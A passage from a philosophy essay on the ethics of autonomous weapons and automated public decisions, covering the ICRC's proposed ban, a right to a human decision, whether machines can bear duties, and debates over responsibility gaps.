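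In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC proposed treaty wording that would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. It gives three main reasons: the risk of unlawful strikes, including on wounded and surrendering soldiers; the likelihood that police would also use the weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort; and misuse by states, armed groups and criminals. The paper mentions ethical concerns in general but doesn't argue from dignity.

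Unlike the ICRC, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends emphasizing the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions, which no technical improvement can satisfy. Campaigners who rely on a machine's inability to tell soldiers from civilians invite engineers to fix the problem. The ICRC's emphasis may still be sensible, since governments that disagree about dignity can agree that nobody should shoot a surrendering soldier. But that case for a ban will weaken if the machines improve.

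The two grounds lead to different conclusions about the munition that circles over a road. Its target profile describes armoured vehicles, so the ban on targeting people wouldn't cover it, even though it kills the crew. The ICRC would instead restrict it to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to places without civilians, which rules out a road that farmers use. The ICRC would also limit how long the munition operates, the area it covers and the number of strikes.

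Treating vehicles and people differently makes legal sense, because a tank remains a military object while a soldier can surrender at any moment. It makes less sense on grounds of dignity, since the tank's crew also die because a system calculated a match. The ICRC said in 2021 that its ethical concerns apply to every autonomous weapon that endangers people, and are most acute for those that target people directly. That supports stricter rules for weapons that target people, but it doesn't explain why a ban should cover only those weapons.

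### What an official owes an applicant

In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Susienka extends the argument to people in authority, such as judges and doctors. They usually have more time than a soldier and already have duties to the particular person in front of them. She argues that even if an AI system always reached the same conclusions as human experts, something would still be missing when it sentenced someone to life in prison or refused to cover a life-saving treatment.

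She thinks nobody bears the moral weight of the decision. Someone would have to endorse the judgement for this individual, knowing what it will mean for their life. Otherwise, the individual doesn't get what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect people are due simply as human moral agents. An official who only passes on a machine's result doesn't give them that respect.

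Susienka thinks officials also lose the habit of questioning rules when they delegate to software, which applies a rule without ever evaluating it. People who have to apply a rule to real cases keep asking whether it is a good one. A caseworker who had to stop someone's housing benefit because two wages arrived in May might well ask.

That claimant is owed a correct answer, and she didn't get one. But even if her income really had risen and the agency was right to stop the payments, an official might owe her at least three other things.

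One argument against delegating some decisions is that people deserve attention to their own cases. Susienka writes, "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". This can't mean that officials must never generalise, because a loan officer who trusts applicants with steady jobs also relies on what people like them tend to do. Software can even use more facts about an individual than a busy official would read, but it can't take her situation seriously.

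Another argument against delegation is that a system can give the cause of a decision without justifying it. A benefits claimant who reads "over limit" learns what caused the decision. A justification would be that she now has enough to live on, and an official who had to tell her that would need to believe it. The ICRC makes a similar distinction about weapons, and says that people feel justly treated when others give them reasons.

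The third is a hearing, a chance to speak, before the decision is made, to someone who might change it. A good online form can provide part of this, since it can collect payslips and correct a date. But the claimant may want to say that the rule itself is unfair to people with irregular paydays. The form might have a box for this, but a wage check cannot treat what she writes as a reason to make an exception. Asaro's appeal to due process applies here in a milder form, because the agency has power over her and she should be able to get an answer from someone who exercises that power.

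Demanding all this for every decision would be excessive. Susienka defends a moral right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and wants the public to settle which. She suggests they will probably concern liberty, health and relationships. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, also count decisions about who receives benefits and burdens among the morally important ones that people are handing to machines. Losing the money for rent seems serious enough to qualify, but being refused credit for building materials probably doesn't. A lender also has no duty of care like a doctor's, though it still has a duty not to discriminate.

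Few claimants will mind if software approves their claims, so an agency could automate approvals and leave every refusal to a person. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims a month and would refuse 800. At half an hour each, the refusals would take 400 hours, or about three officials working 150 hours a month. Spending half an hour on every claim would take 5,000 hours and 34 officials. Susienka doubts that people who only check a machine's output will often overrule it, so the officials would have to decide the refusals themselves.

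MacIntosh (2017) draws the opposite conclusion about public decisions. He thinks people are obliged to automate the making, administration and enforcement of law as far as they can, because engineers can design machines without human biases. Susienka concedes that someone from a group that officials have long treated unfairly may prefer a machine, and she wouldn't prevent them from having one. She also accepts that a machine's decision may sometimes be better than a long delay.

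### Better results, bad clerks, mines and commanders

Defenders of autonomous weapons often reply that a machine may harm fewer people. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* uses Arkin's point that soldiers commit war crimes frighteningly often, so a weapon only has to do better than the average soldier. If tests show that it does, this is a good answer to the argument about codifying judgement. It could also outweigh the objection about right reasons, as Purves and colleagues allow.

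The ICRC rejects the comparison between machines and soldiers. It would instead compare people who use weapons on targets they choose with those who use them on targets they haven't specifically chosen, and it says the second practice makes every existing difficulty worse. This is the right comparison, but its result depends on evidence and may differ between weapons.

Better results don't answer the argument from dignity if dignity is a side constraint. But its defenders should then admit that the constraint could lead to more deaths. Suppose that soldiers would kill ten civilians while taking a town and machines would kill six. If an army refuses to use the machines, a person decides about each enemy fighter, but four more civilians die, and they have dignity too. It is more plausible to treat dignity as a weighty reason that a large enough difference in deaths could override, much as Susienka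 does for civilian decisions.

A second reply is that real soldiers and clerks often act for bad reasons or for none. Purves and colleagues answer that an army can't keep out every sociopath, but that this is very different from a policy of sending large numbers of them to war. The answer works less well for an office. An agency that gives a caseworker 67 seconds per file already has a policy of deciding without attention, and claimants would lose little if software replaced her. But the agency's existing failure to give claimants attention doesn't show that it never owed them any.

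Mines and thermostats also act without reasons, yet hardly anyone objects to them on that ground. The objection doesn't apply to thermostats because nobody has a claim to a human decision about the heating, but mines are a harder case. Purves and colleagues say that an ordinary mine doesn't choose whom to kill. A smart mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would choose, and without the right reasons, so the objection applies to it but not to the ordinary mine. They admit that the smart mine could still be a moral improvement.

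The argument from dignity has the awkward implication that making a weapon more discriminating exposes it to a new objection. The line between choosing a target and being set off by one is also vague, and narrow components fall close to it. The ICRC avoids this problem by counting mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and it cites the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines as a precedent. But states banned those mines because of their indiscriminate effects, so the precedent supports the ICRC's legal case much more than it supports the argument from dignity.

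The last reply is that a person's reasons for deploying the machine are enough. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) points out that these weapons inherit their goals from people, and that morality belongs to the system as a whole. For narrow components, this is the best answer to the argument about right reasons. The commander is the one who acts, and she may have excellent reasons for using the munition. The munition is not a sociopath, because it isn't a person who fails to care as they should.

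Whether those reasons also satisfy the argument from dignity depends on what they cover. When she attacks empty vehicles in a depot, they cover everything the munition is likely to hit. When she releases it over a road for two hours, she has reasons for the launch but none for killing the people in the vehicle it hits, because she doesn't know they exist. MacIntosh would reply that sending a robot is ethically not much different from sending a soldier, whom a general doesn't directly control either. But a soldier can look at the person in front of him and decide not to shoot.

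The officials who wrote the benefits rule are in the same position as the commander. They have good reasons for an income limit but none for stopping this claimant's rent money. Their agency can have someone consider her case and make that decision before it sends the refusal. The commander could likewise choose each target herself, but then the weapon would no longer be autonomous.

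## Can a machine without moral agency be bound by duties?

A soldier's handbook and a munition's software could both contain the rule never to fire on someone who is surrendering. The soldier has a duty to follow it. If the munition has no duties, the rule in its software must be somebody else's duty or no duty at all, and anyone who wants to make an exception needs to know which. In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) distinguish the effects that robots cause from the rules that robots ought to follow. That "ought" could mean that the robot has an obligation, or only that engineers should build it to behave that way.

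### Morality without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argued that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They count a system as an agent if it has three properties:

- *Interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

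Whether a system has these properties depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider. For example, an approval algorithm might refuse claims it scores as probable frauds and recalculate its weights every night. Officials who see only claims and decisions will notice that it now refuses claims it would have approved last year, so at their level it is adaptable. Its engineers can also see that the method of recalculation never changes, so at their level it is not adaptable.

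The Finnish scorecard would fail this test at any ordinary level, because it does nothing until an application arrives and can't change how it assigns points. A munition with fixed software can change state without a stimulus, for example by ending its search after two hours, but it can't adapt.

Floridi and Sanders then treat morality as a threshold on the features an observer can see. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. A benefits agency might decide that its filter must never refuse a claim without first asking for evidence. A single such refusal would make the filter evil in this sense, however many claimants it had helped. It would make no sense to blame the filter, and Floridi and Sanders don't suggest doing so. They distinguish accountability, which belongs to whatever is the source of the good or evil, from responsibility.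 People can deal with an accountable machine by repairing, disconnecting or deleting it.

Floridi and Sanders's account gives people one vocabulary for software, animals and organisations, but it doesn't give the software a duty. Similarly, a bridge can fail a load test, but the duty to meet the standard belongs to its engineers. Somebody also has to choose the threshold. If an agency tolerates wrongly refusing 5% of honest claimants, a filter that wrongly refuses 4% counts as morally good on this account. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) makes the related objection that no level of abstraction is the natural one, and that the level at which Floridi and Sanders find moral agents is too artificial and too simple.

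### Intentions, tables and pain

Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents, because acting requires an intention to act and a computer has none of its own. Its designers' intentions still shape what it does, and its users add theirs, so it isn't morally neutral like a rock. Floridi and Sanders can reply that they left intentions out of their account on purpose, since nobody can directly observe another person's intentions either. That difficulty matters less for a fraud filter, whose designers wrote their intentions down in a specification. Brey (2014) more modestly calls such a component a "moral factor", meaning a part of a network that has moral implications, and thinks this is a sound alternative to calling artefacts moral agents.

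In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) imagine a machine controlled entirely by a table and compare the user's view of the machine with the designer's. If the machine can't modify its table, the designer's view shows how it differs from a human being. They conclude that such a machine isn't a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. A credit scorecard is almost literally a table of this kind. They then consider a machine that can modify its whole table, can learn, and has something like intentions. They argue that even if this machine met all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions, its designer would keep strong moral responsibility.

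Floridi and Sanders could accept the conclusion about learning machines, because they never said that a moral machine relieves its designer of responsibility. They have more reason to resist the conclusion about fixed tables, because it gives the designer's view priority over the user's. A neuroscientist with a detailed enough view of a brain might also find fixed rules for how it learns. That would suggest that seeing a mechanism is not enough to rule out moral agency, but it wouldn't show that a table of points has duties.

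Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms can be neither autonomous nor accountable, mainly because they aren't sentient. She compares them to moral zombies, imaginary beings that behave like moral agents but feel nothing. In her view, one must have experienced pain to understand what it means to inflict it, and an agent without moral understanding can't be morally responsible.

One reply to Véliz is that people can't verify each other's sentience either, yet they hold each other responsible. Another is that a person born unable to feel pain can still know that stabbing someone is wrong, though Véliz could answer that this person has at least felt fear or grief. Neither reply shows that a narrow component is a moral agent, because even a moral agent without feelings would have to respond to moral reasons, and a fraud filter doesn't. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI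 systems in general have genuine agency, because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives and can't reflect critically on themselves. This describes a fraud filter well, though it is debatable for the most general systems.

### The argument that machines are exempt

If moral duties don't bind a machine, perhaps it should do things that would be wrong for a person. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves defended this idea in *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*, a chapter in a collection that Oxford University Press published in 2017. Their argument goes roughly like this:

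1. Side constraints bind only moral agents.
2. Robots are not moral agents.
3. So no side constraint applies to what a robot does.
4. What a robot does can still have better or worse results.
5. So a robot should do whatever has the best results, even where a person could not permissibly do the same.

Robots should therefore act like consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, even if consequentialism is false as a theory of what people should do.

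The conclusion about what a robot "should" do makes sense even if the robot has no duties, as long as "should" means only that one result would be better than another. In the same way, it would be better for an avalanche to hit an empty hut than a full one. Floridi and Sanders would call some robots moral agents, but that doesn't refute the second premise, which concerns agents that can recognise a constraint and act on it.

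The first premise is more open to dispute. A side constraint forbids each agent from doing certain things, rather than requiring everyone to reduce the number of wrongs in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a "utilitarianism of rights", which counts violations of rights among the bad results to be minimised. A follower of that theory would commit one murder to prevent five, whereas someone who believes in side constraints would refuse, because her duty is not to murder anyone herself. A robot has no duty of its own to weigh, so the premise looks right on this understanding of constraints.

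In *Autonomised harming*, which is about narrow AI in cars and weapons, Eggert (2023) uses the term "Perverting Permissibility" for the possibility that an impermissible act becomes permissible just because people have handed it to a machine. For example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth off a footbridge and into its path. Many people think it would be wrong to push him, and part of the wrong may lie in the pusher's willingness to use him this way. If a robot pushes him instead, that part of the wrong is missing, so the act may become permissible.

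Eggert suggests focusing on the victims instead. Engineers could give a weapon the rule "never kill civilians" because civilians have a right not to be killed, whatever kind of thing kills them. But the five people in the trolley's path are potential victims too, and counting victims would favor pushing the man off the footbridge to save them. Her suggestion works only if a person's right not to be killed is stronger than other people's claim to be rescued. Many people who believe in rights think it is. If they are right, the man has a complaint even when a robot pushes him, and the remaining problem is finding someone he can complain to.

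### Duties that pass through the machine

Rights usually correspond to duties, so it is puzzling how anything without duties could violate a right. Eggert considers three solutions and finds none satisfactory. One is to treat the harm as bad luck, like a lightning strike, but then the victims would seem to have suffered no wrong. Another is Judith Thomson's view that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. Jeff McMahan objected that a falling boulder or a charging tiger can't be subject to a moral constraint, and so can't violate a right.

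A third solution is to build the machine to act as though it had duties. Eggert compares such a machine to a person in a closed room who produces moral decisions by following a rulebook. She objects that doing one's duty involves knowing that one is constrained and caring about getting it right. Her objection is a good reason to deny that the machine does its duty, but the person who wrote the rulebook may have understood all of it.

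Eggert mentions the obvious reply that the people who designed or activated the machine violate the victim's rights. She sets it aside because she is interested in systems so independent that their harms can't be traced to any human breach of duty. The reply deserves more weight for narrow decision systems, because an engineer knows what kinds of target a munition can select, and an agency knows that its filter will refuse some honest people.

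Suppose a shopkeeper fixes a gun to the back door so that it will shoot anyone who breaks in, and it kills a burglar. Side constraints don't bind the gun, but the shopkeeper can't use this as a defence, because the shopkeeper's duty not to kill covers setting up things that kill.

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves accept a version of this point. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of the collection *Robot Ethics 2.0*, creating robots that seek the best results can be impermissible, even if a robot's ethics ought to be consequentialist, because the people who create them are moral agents. It may therefore be better for an existing robot to push the man off the footbridge, but still wrong for anyone to build it and put it there.

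The rules a machine must follow depend on whose duties it carries out. Eggert points out that a driver may save her own life instead of sacrificing it for five strangers, whereas a government has to regard all citizens' lives as equally valuable. If the government sets the rules for every self-driving car, a car may have to give its owner's life less priority than the owner could. This difference comes from the government's duties, not from any property of the car.

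Eggert also argues that weapons need stricter rules than soldiers. Fear and poor information may partly excuse a soldier who kills an innocent person under fire, because they left no chance to judge carefully, but they can't excuse a robot. Yet an excuse doesn't make the killing permissible, so the soldier has still broken the same rule that the weapon would follow. The argument works better when applied to engineers, who write the rule months earlier, have time to test it, and can't use fear as an excuse.

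Unlike soldiers and drivers, designers decide before anyone knows who will be in danger, which may loosen their duties. Suppose six people each have an equal chance of being any of the six in a future accident. Software that always saves the five rather than the one cuts each person's risk of death from 5 in 6 to 1 in 6, so all six have reason to welcome it. Eggert thinks something like this could justify collision-avoidance software, if the people who bear the risks also benefit and would reasonably consent. She limits the argument to harm caused as a side effect; without that limit, it would also justify robots that push people off footbridges.

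### Designers who are unsure

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that some forms of moral uncertainty can make it permissible, and sometimes obligatory, for an engineer to build a robot that follows a moral theory she thinks is false. An engineer who is fairly sure that only outcomes matter might still build in a constraint, because leaving it out would be terrible if she were wrong. The same reasoning could lead a firm believer in constraints to relax one when enough lives depended on it. This reasoning is hard to turn into a calculation because there is no agreed unit for comparing the wrong of using a person with the loss of a life.

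She may also doubt that the machine will do what she intends. D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, is concerned with far more powerful systems, but one of its points applies here. People can't be more confident that a machine is acting rightly than they are that all of the following are true:

- its rules are correct
- the engineers instilled them reliably
- the machine applies them correctly to particular cases
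- it approximates them well where it can't apply them directly

If each of the four is 95% likely and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only about 81%. This is a reason for caution about any coded morality, including constraints. Caution is especially important for a machine that is allowed to kill people whenever its predictions support doing so, because one wrong prediction can cause a death.

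### A gun that could save five people

An army guards a checkpoint with an automatic gun. A driverless lorry that appears to carry a bomb is heading for five aid workers. The gun can stop the lorry by hitting its engine, but the wreck will crush a motorcyclist riding alongside.

Now suppose that armour protects the engine. The lorry brakes for obstacles, so the gun could stop it by shooting a motorcyclist riding ahead, who would fall into its path. In both versions one bystander dies and five people live, but only the second plan depends on the motorcyclist being there, because it uses his body as an obstacle.

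If the argument for exempting machines is right, it would be better for the gun to fire in both versions. Many people who believe in side constraints would let a soldier fire at the engine if she could not save the five in a less harmful way, but would not let her shoot the motorcyclist to make the lorry brake. If designers' duties extend to what their machine does, the engineers may build a gun that fires at the engine but not one that shoots the motorcyclist. In the second version, four more people would die under this restriction than if the gun fired, but the same would be true if a soldier refused to shoot the motorcyclist.

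Uncertainty increases the difference between the two approaches. Suppose the lorry has a 30% chance of carrying a bomb and shooting the motorcyclist has an 80% chance of stopping it. The shot would save an expected 0.3 × 0.8 × 5 = 1.2 lives and kill one person, so a gun that maximises expected lives will fire. Over 100 such alarms, it would save about 120 aid workers and kill 100 motorcyclists, about 70 of them when there was no bomb.

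Someone who judges such a gun by its outcomes could still object to it. An enemy who knew how it worked could send empty lorries to make the army kill civilians. Local people would stop trusting the army, and drivers might avoid the road even when they needed a hospital. These harms may outweigh the gun's benefits, but unlike the motorcyclist's complaint about being used, this objection depends on the facts.

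Eggert doubts that engineers could translate such moral distinctions into code, or that a machine could learn them from examples. She also worries that nobody may be able to tell whether an opaque weapon killed someone deliberately or as a side effect. The engineers of this gun don't need a general theory of intention, because they can allow it to aim only at the lorry. That rule excludes shooting the motorcyclist to make the lorry brake, and the gun doesn't have to understand anything to follow it. The gun would still need a separate limit on expected deaths to determine how many bystanders it may endanger when it fires at the lorry.

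### A fraud filter that could protect a fund

A flood-relief agency has €10,000 left in its fund and pays grants of €1,000. Ten claims match the pattern of a known fraud, but one of them comes from an honest woman who uses the same bank branch as the fraudsters. At least ten other honest people will apply later. The agency could pay all ten suspicious claims, have its filter refuse them, or spend €100 investigating each, which would always reveal the truth.

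| Policy for the ten suspicious claims | Honest people who get a grant |
|---|---|
| Pay them all | 1 |
| Refuse them all | 10 |
| Investigate each one | 9 |

The investigations cost €1,000. The woman gets her grant, and the remaining €8,000 pays for eight others. If the only aim is to help as many honest people as possible, the filter should refuse all ten claims without investigating, which would help one more person overall but deny the woman her grant.

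Counting more of the consequences might change the answer. The woman loses more than a grant, because the agency has treated her as a fraudster. If that treatment does more harm than one grant does good, investigating has the better outcome. If it does less, the agency must decide whether it owes her an investigation anyway.

Unlike the motorcyclist whose body would stop the lorry, the applicant isn't used to protect the fund, which would be just as safe if she had never applied. Her complaint is that she met the conditions for a grant and the agency refused her because of what nine other people did. The agency owes her a decision on her own claim, and it can't avoid that duty by letting a filter refuse her. This seems a good enough reason to accept nine grants instead of ten.

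The duty can't be unlimited. If each investigation cost €900, the agency would spend €9,000 on them and have only enough left for the woman's grant, so nine other honest people would go without. At that price, the agency could reasonably refuse the claims, at least for now, and invite her to send more evidence.

The agency can also correct a refusal later, as long as it keeps some money in reserve. D'Alessandro gives reversibility as one reason for putting safety first when advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and a fund can apply the same reasoning on a much smaller scale by suspending doubtful claims instead of rejecting them. The army can't do this at the checkpoint, where a mistake will be permanent whether or not the gun fires.

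The argument from shared risk also has limited force here, since this woman doesn't share the risk equally with everyone else. If she keeps her account at that branch, the filter may refuse her every time she applies, just as a lender always refuses some good payers because of their district.

### When a rule may give way

Engineers could code a rule such as "aim only at the lorry" or "investigate before refusing" the same way whatever they believed about machine duties, but their beliefs matter when someone asks for an exception.

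| What the rule is | When it may give way | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's own duty | When a stronger duty of the machine outweighs it | The machine, which should refuse an improper order as a soldier should |
| The designer's duty, carried out by the machine | When the people responsible could permissibly do the act themselves, or when the person it protects consents | People with the authority to do the act, who answer for it as their own |
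| A device for better outcomes | When breaking it would reliably do more good, counting the effects of allowing exceptions | Whoever predicts the results best, which might be the machine |

*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) shows how designers can build search-and-rescue machines that treat rules differently. One version carries out its assigned task and follows rules such as a ban on entering hazardous areas. Another rescues extra victims whenever this improves the overall result, even if it has to break a rule. A third looks for extra rescues but stays within the rules. A programmer who chooses among them has to decide when the machine may break a rule, whether or not anyone believes the machine has duties.

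It is hard to make sense of the rule as a narrow component's own duty, because someone would have to judge whether a stronger duty outweighed it, and neither the gun nor the filter can do that. Engineers may still have reason to prevent operators from overriding the rule. If nobody may shoot the motorcyclist to make the lorry brake, the engineers' own duty gives them a reason to leave out any control that would allow it. An ethical governor that lets two officers release a blocked attack should therefore let them do so only if some person could permissibly carry out that attack.

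The other two readings often lead to the same design. A gun that can't reliably distinguish a bomb from a load of cement shouldn't make exceptions, whether the rule expresses a duty or just prevents mistakes. The two readings support different designs when the predictions improve. Suppose the gun calculates a 99% chance that the lorry carries a bomb and a 99% chance that shooting the motorcyclist will stop the lorry. The expected saving is now about 4.9 lives for one death. If the rule was only a safeguard against bad predictions, the army has a strong reason to remove it. But if the rule carries out a duty to the motorcyclist, better predictions don't change that duty, though someone who thinks such duties can be overridden in extreme cases might still ask how many lives would be enough.

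Consent matters differently for a duty owed to someone than for a rule that is only a means to better outcomes. If the woman applying to the relief fund has other savings and agrees to let the agency put her claim aside until it has paid people in greater need, the agency no longer wrongs her by leaving the claim undecided, because she can waive a duty owed to her. An agency that saw the rule only as a means to better outcomes would treat her agreement as one more fact about the likely results, and it could set her claim aside without asking her.

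## Is anyone left to blame when the machine causes harm?

If the rules in a component carry out people's duties, somebody should have to answer when the component does harm. Suppose a housing agency appoints a committee to commission an algorithm for approving claims. A contractor trains the algorithm on past claims, and it keeps adjusting itself as new ones arrive. A year later it refuses an honest woman's claim, and she loses her flat. The contractor had met the specification, the committee had seen good test results, and nobody at the agency had looked at her claim. Some philosophers think blame is fitting in a case like this, even though there may be nobody who deserves it.

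### Machines that keep learning

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* named this problem in 2004. Matthias starts from the usual principle that people are responsible only for what they knowingly control. With ordinary machines, the instructions for use determine who has control. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible because they knew what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, loses it in a hole through no fault of their own. Society then absorbs the cost.

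The argument then goes like this:

1. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so its behaviour depends partly on what it meets after it leaves its makers.
2. Its programmers can't predict that behaviour. If it is a neural network, they can't read its rules either. Some machines learn by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they work.
3. Its operators can't supervise it if it works too fast for them or has better information than they do.
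4. So neither programmers nor operators have enough control for anyone to hold them responsible fairly.
5. Society can't give up such machines, because simpler programs can't do the same jobs.

In one of Matthias's examples, lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but it could not have predicted this wait.

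The second step is weaker than it looks. Matthias says that knowing a machine's error rate doesn't help, because a statistic guarantees nothing about a particular case. But people often answer for risks they know only as statistics. A brewery that knows one bottle in 10,000 will burst can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which one. Matthias also discusses lung cancer detection software that its designers deliberately made more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a tumour. They foresaw the false alarms and can defend their choice, so this is a poor example of a responsibility gap.

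The argument also doesn't apply to every component. The Finnish scorecard didn't learn anything after its designers set the points, and Matthias agrees that people can inspect and correct explicit rules.

### The bombing of surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a crewless aircraft whose software deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. Perhaps the software calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow thinks nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can answer for the deaths in it. An army owes its enemies at least that much respect, and courts couldn't prosecute war crimes otherwise. He considers three candidates:

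- *The programmer* is to blame if the design was negligent. But the makers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk. And the more autonomous a weapon is, the less its choices reflect its original program. Blaming the programmer would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- *The commander* seems to be in the position of an officer who orders artillery fire, and who answers for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence what it does without determining it.
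- *The machine* could deserve blame only if people could punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer. The suffering would have to be real enough for people to feel remorse if they had punished the wrong machine. But a machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is wrong, because either nobody is held responsible for the harm they cause or an officer is blamed unfairly. He compares them to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to be held responsible.

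This argument doesn't apply to the munition that circles over a road. Sparrow accepts that the weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and so is this munition. It only matches shapes to a profile, and the army can measure its error rate, so the commander who releases it is as responsible for its errors as an artillery officer is for stray shells. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that even for more independent weapons, the military chain of command makes it possible to work out who is responsible.

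### Is a responsibility gap a contradiction?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define a responsibility gap by the first two statements below, and argue that they are inconsistent:

1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
2. There is no human being whom people can blame for it.
3. If blame is fitting, people have a reason to assign it.
4. If people have a reason to assign blame, they can assign it.
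5. So if blame is fitting, people can assign it.
6. So 1 and 2 can't both be true.

The third premise follows from how they use the word "fitting". The fourth applies the general principle that nobody has a reason to do the impossible ("reason implies can").

The last step needs the further premise that only human beings can deserve blame. If organisations can be moral agents, the housing agency might deserve blame when none of its staff do, and statements 1 and 2 would both be true. But this wouldn't leave any blame unassigned, so it wouldn't support the belief in gaps.

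The fourth premise is the weakest. Suppose a woman's brother has died, but she is in shock and can't yet grieve. Grief is still a fitting response. If people have a reason to respond in whatever way is fitting, she has a reason to do something she can't do, and the principle is false. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that grief is fitting in a sense that doesn't involve reasons, but then a believer in gaps could say the same about blame.

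The word "can" is also a problem. An arsonist who leaves no trace deserves blame, even though nobody will ever find out who it was. So in the premise, "people can assign blame" has to mean that there is a culprit, not that people are able to identify one. But on that reading, the premise is that there is never a reason to blame unless somebody deserves it. Believers in gaps deny exactly this, and a principle about what people are able to do doesn't settle the disagreement.

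People who believe in responsibility gaps can also avoid the contradiction by changing the definition. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich describes a gap as a case where a minimal agent does something and nobody is responsible for it, but a person would have been responsible for doing the same thing. Such cases are clearly possible, though it is less clear that anything is wrong with them.

### Accidents, enablers and small children

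Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have three further points, which don't depend on the charge of incoherence.

They first point out that a bad result, or even a wrong action, doesn't show that anyone is to blame. If the committee tested its algorithm properly and nobody could have foreseen the error, the woman lost her flat through an accident. The algorithm is exempt from blame and the people have an excuse, so there is no blame left to assign.

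Blame can also be indirect, as it is for a manager who buys a discriminatory credit score. In one example, a machine injures a factory worker because safety officers never put in the required protection. The people running the factory that day have an excuse, but the safety officers don't. Neither does a committee that never asked how its algorithm treats people with irregular wages. Indirect blame also answers the worry that companies will use machines as a loophole, because anyone who sets up a machine to escape blame is to blame for doing that.

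Finally, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accuse Sparrow of anthropomorphism. Sparrow observes that a human who bombed surrendering soldiers would immediately face a war crimes charge, and concludes that something is missing when a machine does it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine without moral agency is more like a young child, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a young child does damage. But child soldiers are Sparrow's own example, and their killings horrify people. The best explanation for that horror is that adults gave them guns, and those adults are to blame. So the comparison with children mainly supports the point about indirect blame.

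Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object to treating harms as accidents whenever a machine's overall risk is low enough. An employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average is still responsible for a wrong she commits. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can answer that the employee is a moral agent and the machine isn't. The objection has more force against the people behind the machine. If an agency expects its algorithm to refuse 20 honest people a year, it can't excuse the refusals as unforeseen. It has to justify them, for example on the grounds that every available alternative would have refused more honest people. Even with a good justification, it owes those people an explanation and a way to put things right.

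Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would hold users responsible from the start. They argue that a machine has no right of its own to act freely, so a user who sends it out lends it their right and keeps the duties that go with it. They also reject as scapegoating any proposal that a senior person should sign a "blank check" for whatever the machine does. Their own proposal seems open to a similar complaint when the user has taken every reasonable precaution.

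### Which gaps survive?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count the gap in blame as only one of at least four responsibility gaps, which can also arise without machine learning.

| Gap | What is missing | Example at the housing agency |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | Everyone involved in the refusal has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to one another | The caseworker can't tell the woman why the agency refused her |
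| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | The committee can't answer a journalist because the contractor keeps the weightings secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to meet it | The contractor's engineers consider only accuracy, and the committee assumes that they have checked for fairness |

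Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's reply mostly closes the culpability gap. When everyone has an excuse, either the excuse can be traced to someone who should have acted earlier, or blame isn't fitting. It is still hard to divide blame among many people, but large bureaucracies had this problem long before computers.

The other three gaps remain. The committee could be plainly to blame for the refusal and still be unable to explain it to anyone. The gap in active responsibility also helps explain why someone can so often be blamed indirectly, since people who neglect a duty to prevent harm are to blame for the harm that follows.

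In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes replacing the traditional concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is difficulty in finding out who is to blame, and a *control misalignment* is control in the wrong place. The two need different remedies. If a contractor can change an algorithm's cut-off whenever it likes while a committee answers for the refusals, good records will show who changed what, but the contractor will still have control that the committee ought to have.

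*Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) traces the whole dispute to an older one about what role reactions such as resentment should have in a theory of responsibility. This fits the argument over the fourth premise, which did not depend on how the machine worked.

### The desire to punish

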